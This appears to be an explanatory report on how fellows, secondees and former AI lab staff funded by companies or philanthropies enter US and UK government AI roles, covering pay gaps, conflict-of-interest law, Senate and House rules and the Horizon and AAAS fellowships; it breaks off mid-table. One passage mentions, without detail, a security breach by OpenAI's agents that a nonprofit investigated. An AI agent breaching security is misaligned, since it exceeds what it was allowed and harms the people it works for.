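# Industry-funded fellows and AI company staff in government AI roles

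## Who places outside staff in government AI roles, and who pays them

Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence, or test AI systems for dangers, need staff who know how the systems work. Few career civil servants do, so the United States and Britain bring in many of these people from outside. Some are fellows, whom a nonprofit programme selects and pays to work in a government office for a fixed term. Universities and companies lend others, and some come from frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose models. All of these arrangements are placements, meaning that they put a person with a past or present outside funder or employer into a government job. Placements give the government knowledge it lacks, but they also risk giving whoever pays the person, or may pay them next, influence over public decisions.

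The need is clearest in testing. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes how, before such a body existed, only AI companies could check whether a new model would help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and they had a commercial reason to release it whatever they found. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST.

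### The pay gap

The AI Security Institute's job advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, gives a salary range of £65,000 to £145,000. The top salary consists of £71,525 in ordinary civil service base pay and a £73,475 "technical allowance". The institute also pays a pension contribution of 28.97% of base pay, worth about £20,700 at the top of the range. It expected to fill the advertised post at £85,000 to £95,000. Only senior leaders can earn more than £145,000, which The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* converts to about $195,000.

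*Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports an average cost of $106,920 a month per employee, citing Anthropic's prospectus. That is nearly $1.3 million a year, between six and seven times AISI's pay ceiling. At OpenAI, stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. These averages cover every kind of job, and shares can lose value, so they are a rough guide to what any one researcher gives up. The gap is probably wider for the specialists a testing institute wants. The New York Times reports that many AISI staff gave up packages worth several million dollars.

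Budgets differ even more than salaries. CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, an amount Anthropic spends on its staff roughly every thirteen hours, based on the rate in its prospectus.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile of one fellowship provider, adds that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government, which it attributes to slow and confusing hiring as well as low pay. Founders Pledge advises donors and wrote the profile to recommend a donation, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. A count of PhDs also leaves out engineers and policy specialists who learned the subject elsewhere. But the pay figures don't depend on the profile's argument, and they are also consistent with a shortage.

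Government can recruit experts without someone else paying them. AISI's recruits took a pay cut, and some of them spoke of a government "tour of duty". A pay cut may be easier to accept for someone who already owns shares in a successful lab, but those shares then create a conflict of interest.

### Five routes into government

A fellowship programme selects fellows by competition and offers them to host offices (the congressional offices, agencies or institutes where they will work). The Horizon Institute for Public Service and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) run such programmes.

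The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) allows universities, state and local governments and eligible nonprofits, but not ordinary companies, to assign staff temporarily to federal agencies. During an IPA assignment, the person remains employed by their home organisation, which can keep paying their salary. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, supported staff in federal agencies partly through these assignments.

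When a company employee takes leave to work in government, the government rather than the company pays their salary, and they keep a job to return to. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that recruits technologists with the help of partner companies, hires some of its staff on these terms.

A secondee works temporarily for another organisation, while their home employer usually keeps paying them and expects them back. IPA assignments are legally a special case of secondment. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page mentions both secondments and consulting contracts. In 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, advertised a post as a loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months. In the British civil service, a person on loan normally comes from another department, and a secondee from outside government.

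Finally, a government can hire someone who has resigned from a lab. AISI's 2026 advert lists alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind among the institute's staff.

| Route | Who selects | Who pays | Who supervises | Financial tie that can remain | Usual next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fellow | The programme, then the host office | A nonprofit, with its funders' money | Host office | The stipend, for the whole term | A policy job in government or at a think tank |
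| IPA assignee | The agency, by agreement with the home employer | Agency, home employer or both | Agency | Salary and post at the home employer | Back to the home employer |
| Company employee on leave | The agency; the company approves the leave | Government | Agency | A job to return to, and often shares | Back to the company |
| Secondee | The home employer offers, the host office accepts | Usually the home employer, which government may repay | Host office | Salary, post and any shares | Back to the home employer |
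| Direct hire from a lab | Government | Government | Government | Shares not yet sold | Open: government, a nonprofit or a lab again |

The host office directs the work on every route, but incentives vary, only partly because of who pays. An employee on leave gets no monthly pay from the company but will return to managers who remember how the company fared. Many also hold restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of company shares delivered in instalments, usually only while the holder is still employed. Resigning normally forfeits the remaining instalments, which gives employees a good reason to ask for leave instead.

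Fellows are less closely tied to their funder, the person or body that ultimately supplies the money, because they have no job waiting there. Founders Pledge reports that every Horizon fellow who had finished by the time of its review stayed in policy or public service. Supporters read that as proof that the programme builds public capacity. A sceptic would answer that fellows who want a career in the field still have reason to stay on good terms with the few foundations that pay for many of its jobs.

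Even direct hires, who seem to have the fewest conflicts of interest because the lab no longer pays them, may own shares in it worth far more than a salary. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI to avoid a conflict of interest. The New York Times put the company's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that it listed on the stock market at $1.5 trillion in November 2026, a 375-fold rise before allowing for dilution by later share issues. Hogarth called the sale "expensive" but the right choice. Someone who had kept such a stake while working on Anthropic's models would have had far more to gain financially from the company than from the government job.

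### Three kinds of money

Critics and journalists often describe these people as "industry-funded". The phrase runs together three sources of money that give a funder quite different interests.

Some companies fund placements directly, as when a lab keeps paying an employee on secondment or sponsors a fellowship. These companies have a clear interest because the government may buy, test or regulate their products.

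Some of the money comes from foundations endowed by technology founders. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, is the largest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. AI policy may affect such a donor's wealth, depending on what the donor still owns. Facebook's parent company, Meta, for example, builds AI models.

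Stakeholder money comes from donors or foundations that hold shares in AI companies. Moskovitz is also in this group because he was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it, according to a New York Times report reproduced in part in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell whether it pays for people in government.

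Donations from people who hold shares in AI companies are about to grow. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the listing price, and many employees will be free to sell or donate most of their shares from spring 2027. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic executives and will probably be one of two main channels for the new giving. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at the listing price, into a Public Benefit Fund. It is hard to find a principled way to decide whether a grant from that fund is company money or philanthropy.

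This is why the label is disputed. Bass (2026), a critic writing on social media, alleges that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, and that the safety groups it supports therefore need the company to succeed. The post is an accusation, not evidence, and the couple's spokesman would not confirm the holding it describes. A milder version of the worry does not rely on an undisclosed holding. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such philanthropy depends on AI companies going public.

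Those who reject the label say these donors want things the industry mostly does not. Moskovitz told the New York Times that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", an unlikely request from an investor seeking a higher share price. Coefficient Giving's chief executive told Semafor that guardrails for AI are a natural job for philanthropy, because government moves slowly and companies should not regulate themselves.

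The reply is a reasonable answer to the charge of profit-seeking, but not to a separate objection. A funder with strong views on AI policy can shape government through the people it pays, even if it makes no money from the result. "Industry-funded" does not describe that problem, and disclosing shareholdings would not resolve it. For any given placement, it is more useful to ask what the funder stands to gain or lose from the decisions the person works on and, separately, what the funder wants those decisions to be.

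### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest arises when an official has a private interest that could improperly influence their public work. An honest official can have one without doing anything wrong. An AISI researcher who owns Anthropic shares has an actual conflict when testing an Anthropic model, and a potential conflict when working on something unrelated if they could move to the Anthropic tests next month. A researcher who sold every share before joining but spent three years at Anthropic has a perceived conflict when testing its models, because a reasonable outsider may still doubt the results. American officials usually call a perceived conflict "apparent". In a letter included in the Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Undertakings* (2025), a nominee for a senior State Department post promised to avoid "any actual or apparent conflict of interest".

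Selling the shares removes an actual conflict of interest but does little about a perceived one, which may come from friendships, habits of thought or hope of a future job.

### Sections 208 and 209

Two American criminal statutes deal with the financial side of these placements. Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code forbids an executive branch employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, such as a contract, an application or an investigation, in which the employee knowingly has a financial interest. Broad policy aimed at no identifiable group generally doesn't count as a "particular matter", but a rule for a single industry can. The employee's own interests include those of a spouse, a minor child or a business partner, any organisation the employee serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee, and anyone with whom the employee is negotiating or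 has arranged a future job. The section therefore covers an official on leave from a lab who has agreed to return, even if the official owns no shares in it. It covers a former lab employee who has sold all their holdings only once they begin negotiating a return. An organisation's donors are not on the list, so the section does not cover the shares of a philanthropist who pays for a fellow.

The official who made the appointment can waive the ban in writing, in advance, after finding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the person's integrity. The public can request a copy of the waiver. Prosecutions are rare. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from TRAC, a research centre that tracks federal enforcement, lists two in fiscal year 2026.

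Section 209 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to accept a salary or salary top-up for government work from anyone but the government, and for anyone else to pay one. The ban does not cover people who serve without government pay or "special Government employees", a class of temporary staff and advisers. Officials may stay in a former employer's pension or stock bonus plan. A company may also lawfully keep paying an employee whom it assigns to an agency under an exchange programme in chapter 37 of title 5. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), which OpenJurist's *18 U.S.C. § 209* lists as the leading case, Boeing had given departing executives lump sums to help make up for the pay cut they would take in government. The Supreme Court found no violation because Boeing had paid the money before the government jobs began.

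A stock plan that section 209 allows an official to keep may still bar that official, under section 208, from working on the company's affairs. Both sections cover the executive branch and a few others, such as the District of Columbia's government, but they don't apply to a fellow in a senator's office.

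## Privately funded AI fellows in congressional offices

As late as October 2026, no member of the US House of Representatives seemed to employ anyone to work only on AI, according to *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026). The aides who cover AI usually cover several other subjects, and they get most of their technical knowledge from committee staff. Fellowship programmes offer these offices a trained specialist who works full time for about a year at no cost to the office.

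### A Horizon fellowship from grant to desk

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the most disputed of these programmes. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside almost $3 million for a first class of 15 fellows. (Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.) Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran the project and turned it into a separate nonprofit. He had spent a few months as an OpenAI contractor and then studied the AI workforce at a Georgetown University think tank. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said the separation had always been the plan and that the funder was "really hands-off" from the beginning.

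According to Open Philanthropy's list of placements, only two of the first 15 fellows went to Congress. A former Nvidia engineer joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, and an adviser to start-ups joined a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Three fellows went to federal agencies and ten to think tanks.

Horizon has since found other money, though it is hard to tell whose. Tax filings collected by Grantable, a grants database, show about $30 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Another 59% came through donor-advised funds, such as those at the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity; the donor pays money in and later recommends where it should go, but the charity is recorded as the funder. Horizon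 told the Chronicle that it refuses money from anyone who seems to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing who the donors are.

Horizon's call for its 2027 class, reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), describes the process from application to placement. Applicants answer written questions, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. From January to March, those selected train part-time and online in how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers, and then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. In April and May they look for a host office. Fellows decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get more than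 one offer. Once the placement begins, Horizon starts paying the fellow, and the host office directs all of the fellow's work.

Horizon decides who gets into the pool, and its introductions probably affect which offices fellows meet, but it does not assign fellows to particular senators.

A standard Horizon fellow in the 2027 class will receive $130,000 for a 12-month term, which can be renewed once, plus a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits. The base salary in 2023 was $105,000. A new senior grade, for people with about 12 years' experience or more, pays at least $190,000. Junior fellows earn less and can only go to think tanks. The American Political Science Association pays its congressional fellows $66,000 for nine and a half months, or about $83,000 at an annual rate, according to its *Prospective Fellow Resources*. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle in 2023 that Horizon should not pay so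 much that it attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

The programme has grown quickly. The first two classes had 15 and 20 fellows, according to the effective altruism forum post *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*. In a job advertisement from early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service counted more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in training. In its call for the 2027 class, Horizon describes a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni and reports that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time roles in policy and government.

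That retention figure combines government jobs with think tank jobs, and people who apply for a policy fellowship presumably want a policy career already. *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, a study by The People Lab at Harvard, provides a better comparison. It uses data on more than 2,000 applicants to four American programmes to compare fellows with similarly motivated finalists. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship, and a difference remained up to eight years after the fellowship began. The study covers public service fellowships in general, but it makes it plausible that Horizon puts people into government who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

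### Politico's October 2023 investigation

In autumn 2023, Congress was working on its first ambitious AI bills. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for fellows in several of the offices most important to that work. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow.

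| Host office | Why it mattered | What Politico documented | What the office replied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senator Martin Heinrich (Democrat) | One of Schumer's three leads on AI | An AI fellow, who attended a closed Senate forum on AI | The senator decides policy; senior staff supervise the fellow |
| Senator Mike Rounds (Republican) | One of Schumer's three leads on AI | An AI fellow, who attended the same forum | No response |
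| Senator Todd Young (Republican) | One of Schumer's three leads on AI | A biosecurity fellow | The fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Co-author of a plan to license AI developers | An AI fellow who came directly from OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing; the senator makes independent decisions |
| House Science Committee | Writes AI research and standards bills | An AI fellow | Policy staff direct the fellow's work |
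| Senate Commerce Committee | Central to AI rules | An AI fellow, whom the committee later hired | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act |

Politico also named fellows in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks.

The placements and their funding are well documented. There is also good evidence that fellows did substantive work, since Open Philanthropy told them on its web page to expect tasks such as "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues". But Politico did not show that any fellow had written a particular clause or argued for one. Its claim that fellows were helping to shape the bills is a reasonable inference from the offices they worked in.

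The inference is weakest on licensing, the policy that worried critics most. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. The best evidence of anyone lobbying for licences is an email that Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, sent in April 2023 to contacts at another philanthropic network. It contained a detailed licensing proposal, which Alstott said about 40 congressional staffers had already seen. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, but said the grants had no bearing on its recommendations. Alstott was not a Horizon fellow, so although the email shows that people funded by the same foundation wanted licences, it doesn't show that the fellows got the idea into a bill.

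#### Did the fellows steer Congress towards catastrophic risk?

Open Philanthropy was closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and treats catastrophes from advanced AI as a priority. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that this focus would draw lawmakers away from harms that AI systems were already causing, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought the choice of subject might matter a lot because Congress has little time for technology and might pass one AI law and then stop paying attention.

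On this view, a fellow can do harm by filling the agenda with the wrong problem, even without pushing a bad bill. A RAND spokesman answered that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. That is true of analysts, but a Senate committee with a few weeks of floor time may find it harder.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied screening applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Zwetsloot said that the fellows held a range of views and that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". But Politico found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, which said that the programme was open to applicants who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks". It also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. A year later, the sentence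 about global catastrophic risks no longer appeared on Horizon's web page.

Of the 15 fellows in the first class on Open Philanthropy's list, three had worked at research centres devoted to existential or long-term risk. At least two others had worked on bias or fairness in algorithms, which critics thought the network was ignoring. Horizon still recruits partly from the movement, and an effective altruism opportunities board carried the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* notice. A programme can end up with like-minded fellows without screening anyone for their views, if the people who hear about it mostly agree already.

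#### Did licensing help the funder's friends?

The second accusation concerned Open Philanthropy's financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so licences would entrench the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

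Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the idea of a profit motive was "misguided". He said that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised that any returns from the investment would go back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and give smaller rivals an advantage, because start-ups building less dangerous systems would be exempt.

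Raji and Levine may both be right about different start-ups. The exemption helps companies that build small applications, but a start-up that wants to train its own frontier model has to get a licence, which an established lab with lawyers and a safety team will find easier.

The two labs also disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners". If Moskovitz had wanted the fellows to serve Anthropic, in which he had invested, they should have been arguing against Blumenthal's licensing plan.

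Some ethics specialists thought the motive did not matter. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest. Taken literally, this rule would remove most AI fellows from AI policy, because the foundations that fund them nearly always have an interest in AI policy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from" and thought that routing the money through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide its origin.

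Licensing did not become law. Politico's later report *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* said that Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House AI Task Force, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. His co-chair, Ted Lieu, wanted to know what the threat was before legislating. The fellows' presence evidently did not decide the outcome, though it could still have affected which ideas lawmakers considered.

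### The AAAS fellows and company money

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress and federal agencies for 50 years, mostly with money from the government, science foundations and nonprofits. But in the autumn of 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped pay for its "rapid response cohort" of six AI fellows, according to Bordelon's Politico article *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023). Five of the six had doctorates and two had worked at large technology companies. The six fellows went to the offices of Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly, and to the Senate Banking Committee.

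According to AAAS, the five companies supplied about 35% of the money, roughly the cost of two of the six fellows, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. One of the nonprofits, Horizon, contributed $150,000, which Zwetsloot described as "leftover general funds". Impala, a grants database, lists the same sum. Heinrich and Rounds had fellows from both programmes.

The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft's chief executive and was a strategic adviser to OpenAI. Over dinner in July 2023, Mundie told the head of AAAS that the next regular class would arrive too late for the AI debate. He then wrote to friends at the companies, who decided to contribute, and added a small amount of his own money. The fellows were in place by October. Mundie said the effort was his personal initiative, and OpenAI confirmed he had not acted for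 the company.

AAAS said a firewall prevented the companies from influencing who became a fellow or choosing the office where a fellow worked. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI also said they had no role in selecting, training or placing fellows. Nothing in Bordelon's reporting contradicts these statements.

A firewall of this kind stops a company from placing a friendly person with a useful senator, but the company can still decide what sort of programme should exist. Before AAAS selected anybody, Mundie had proposed the subject (AI), the offices where fellows would work (those writing the bills) and the timing, and the companies paid because they liked the proposal. Mundie's defence was that good policy on a new technology requires "the people who actually are doing the stuff". That is a fair argument for asking engineers to testify or brief staff, but a less persuasive one for having their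 industry help pay the staff.

Stretton compared the arrangement to Bank of America or Chase paying for people on the Banking Committee. The comparison is apt because the companies funding the fellows sold the products that Congress was considering regulating. Their interest was clear without the need, as with Horizon, to trace money through a foundation or guess at an investor's motives. Still, Bordelon found no more evidence of a fellow changing a bill than Politico had found in October.

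The host offices mostly defended the practice. A spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, said Brown would always stand up to industry. An aide to Wyden called fellowships an "essential pathway" for finding specialists, but added that offices would need them less if Congress had the money to hire its own. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, said another drawback is that most fellows leave within a year or two and take what they have learned with them.

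The AAAS cohort continued after the emergency that led to its creation. Vanderbilt University (2025) announced that scientists could apply for the cohort's 2026–27 class and that it had been renamed the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI.

Bordelon also found that the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had placed two technology fellows with House members, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Those labels let anyone who met the fellows know who was paying, which the AAAS arrangement did not. Both companies said they had no influence over the choice of fellow or office. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, thought this sponsorship was probably legal and "almost certainly" unethical.

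### TechCongress

TechCongress, a third programme, turned down all company money. Its founder, Travis Moore, had been legislative director to Representative Henry Waxman. Congressional offices without their own expert often get technical advice from lobbyists. Moore told Bordelon that he once had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill, found nobody in Congress who could answer the technical questions, and asked a big technology company instead, which made him "deeply uncomfortable".

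Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, funded the start of TechCongress. By late 2023 the programme had been independent for two years and had sent nearly 100 fellows to Congress. It took no corporate money and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford Foundations. Moore avoided fellowships on a single technology and regarded applicants who wanted to work only on AI as a "red flag".

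TechCongress has since become more like the other programmes. Impala lists $240,000 in grants from Horizon to TechCongress, so money from Horizon's donors may have reached TechCongress fellows too. TechCongress has also created an AI Safety Fellowship with a stipend of $190,000 a year. It presents this as a proof of concept, like the digital services fellowship it launched in 2020, after which the House created and funded its own permanent team.

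Some privately funded TechCongress fellows go on to become publicly funded congressional staff. Moore estimated in 2023 that two-thirds of fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third managed to. *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) lists members of TechCongress' 2025 class whom Congress had hired. One now advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls, and another handles export controls on emerging technology for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The private funder stops paying once Congress hires a fellow, but the office first met that person through a fellowship the funder paid for. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* reports 15 more technologists in House and Senate offices in 2026.

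### House and Senate rules

Sections 208 and 209 do not apply to these fellows, because Congress wrote both for the executive branch. But the bribery law covers people acting for any branch of government, so a company that paid a fellow to change a clause would be committing a crime. Each chamber makes and enforces its own rules for conduct short of bribery.

Politico reported that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows on Capitol Hill, but it is doubtful that the Act covers congressional offices. Its definition of a federal agency names bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not the offices of members or their committees. Those offices take fellows under House and Senate rules.

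Senate Rule 41 requires supervisors to report to the Senate Ethics Committee on anyone who works in their office for more than four weeks while paid by an outside source. The report gives the source and amount of the pay. Supervisors file it when the person starts, at the end of each quarter and when the person leaves, and the Senate's Office of Public Records makes the reports available to the public.

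A Senate office also cannot use an outsider's full-time services for more than 90 days in a calendar year unless the person agrees in writing to follow the Senate Code of Official Conduct as an employee would. (Employees of other parts of the government are exempt.) The code then treats the outside pay as if it were a Senate salary. Senate employees who earn more than about $150,000 file public financial disclosures, so a fellow paid above that level should have to file one too. That would include Horizon's senior fellows and TechCongress's AI safety fellows, but not standard Horizon fellows, whose base salary is $130,000.

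The code also restricts what some fellows can own. Senate Rule 37 requires committee staff who earn more than $25,000 to sell substantial holdings that the committee's actions may directly affect, unless the Ethics Committee approves another arrangement. This does not apply to staff in a senator's personal office, so a fellow who arrived from OpenAI with a large shareholding would face a stricter rule on the Commerce Committee than in Blumenthal's office. The main restriction on personal office staff is a ban on using their position to advance legislation whose principal purpose is to enrich themselves, their families or a narrow group they belong to, and few AI bills would meet that description.

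These rules cover the fellow's own finances and whoever pays the fellow directly. Horizon pays its own fellows, so a supervisor can correctly name Horizon in every quarterly report without mentioning Good Ventures. Similarly, the report for a rapid response fellow could name AAAS without mentioning Microsoft or OpenAI.

The House generally bans the use of private money to run a member's office. Its ethics manual allows interns, fellows and volunteers on the ground that they are there to learn, although a free full-time expert is much like private money. The placement should significantly benefit the participant's education, and the participant should not replace paid staff in their regular duties. Offices are also supposed to avoid conflicts between a fellow's duties and the sponsor's interests. The House's standing rules require no equivalent of the Senate's quarterly report, so it is harder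 for the public to find out which offices have fellows and who pays for them.

The educational theory fits a physicist who has never seen how a bill gets written, but it is harder to apply to a specialist whom an office takes on because none of its paid staff understands the subject. The programmes give this lack of expertise as their main reason for existing.

### The dispute since 2025

The argument moved from licences in 2023 to export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China, by late 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. One was placed in the office of Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would have given American customers priority over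 foreign ones in buying the best chips. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also worked with Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China.

Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill, so the Examiner, like Politico in Blumenthal's case, could show only that a fellow worked in the office that produced the bill. It had firmer evidence about another fellow, who was placed at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Horizon's own profile of that fellow described work "supporting export controls", a policy that many effective altruists favour. The fellow later received an offer to continue working in government.

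This is the best documented overlap between a congressional fellow's work and the preferences of people close to the funder, but it doesn't establish that the funder caused the overlap. Many national security hawks support the same controls for their own reasons, and a committee that wanted the controls would naturally ask its fellow to work on them. Horizon told the Examiner that host organisations drive the fellows' work and that it takes no policy positions. A source close to the institute added that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments or against heavy regulation.

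There were also financial interests on both sides of GAIN. It could have reduced Nvidia's sales abroad, and Nvidia had helped pay for the AAAS fellows in 2023. It could also have helped American chip buyers, including Anthropic. The Examiner later valued the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz had moved to his charity at roughly $500 million.

Horizon has Republican connections that its critics close to the Trump administration have to explain. Cause IQ, which compiles data on nonprofits, lists Michael Kratsios, who became President Trump's science adviser in 2025, among Horizon's board members. Nevertheless, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Critics of the attacks told Forlini that they were a distraction from growing public concern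 about AI. In the same month, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) tied organisations that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic. The suspicion that safety funding serves Anthropic had been one part of the 2023 story, and it was the main subject of Crozier's article.

In October 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced that he would hire his own AI fellow for his personal staff in the Congress that begins in January 2027. "We're going to dedicate an additional person," Moran told Irwin, on top of the aide who handles legislation. He wants someone with a background in AI, policy research or national security. Moran had introduced a bill to require frontier labs to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and had co-sponsored another to ensure that they can shut down their models.

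Irwin writes that a House member is recruiting for the post directly, and contrasts it with the lack of AI specialists employed by members. That suggests the salary will come from the office's public budget, but Irwin doesn't say who will pay, and neither does Moran in the quoted remarks. Congressional offices use "fellow" both for people on their own payroll and for people paid by someone else. If the House pays, Moran's fellow will be an ordinary House employee. If a foundation pays, the appointment will come under the House's guidance on outside-funded fellows. Moran sits on the House Ethics Committee, which interprets that guidance.

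## Philanthropy-funded staff in federal agencies

Sections 208 and 209 apply to fellows in federal agencies but not to those in Congress. Section 209 bans outside salaries, but foundations still pay for agency staff, often through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). According to GAO's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970* (1989), the IPA programme originally aimed to improve cooperation between levels of government by strengthening state and local staffs.

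### How an IPA assignment works

The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* allows a nonprofit to lend staff under the Act only if one of its principal functions is to offer advisory, research, educational or development services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. A think tank that advises agencies can qualify.

The agency that wants the person certifies the nonprofit after reviewing its articles of incorporation, bylaws and tax status. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, doesn't have to approve anything. According to OPM's guidance to agencies, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a certification is permanent and other agencies can rely on it.

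Under the regulations in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), the person must also have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the home employer. This rule suits a physics professor whom NASA borrows for two years, but it is more awkward for a nonprofit that recruits people in order to place them, which would first have to employ each recruit for three months in what could fairly be called a career position.

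The agency, the home employer and the assignee then sign a written agreement. The U.S. Code requires the work to be "of mutual concern" to the agency and the home employer, and the head of the agency must judge that it will benefit both. OPM expects the agreement to cover the goals, benefits to each side, cost split, salary, supervision and applicable conflict-of-interest laws. It should also guarantee that the assignee can return to their old job or a similar one.

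An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to the home employer for at least 12 months before another assignment. Either side can end the assignment early, and it ends automatically if the person stops working for the home employer.

Each assignment is either a detail or an appointment. The differences matter for outside funding, as the U.S. Code and GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) explain. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

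| | Detail | Appointment |
| --- | --- | --- |
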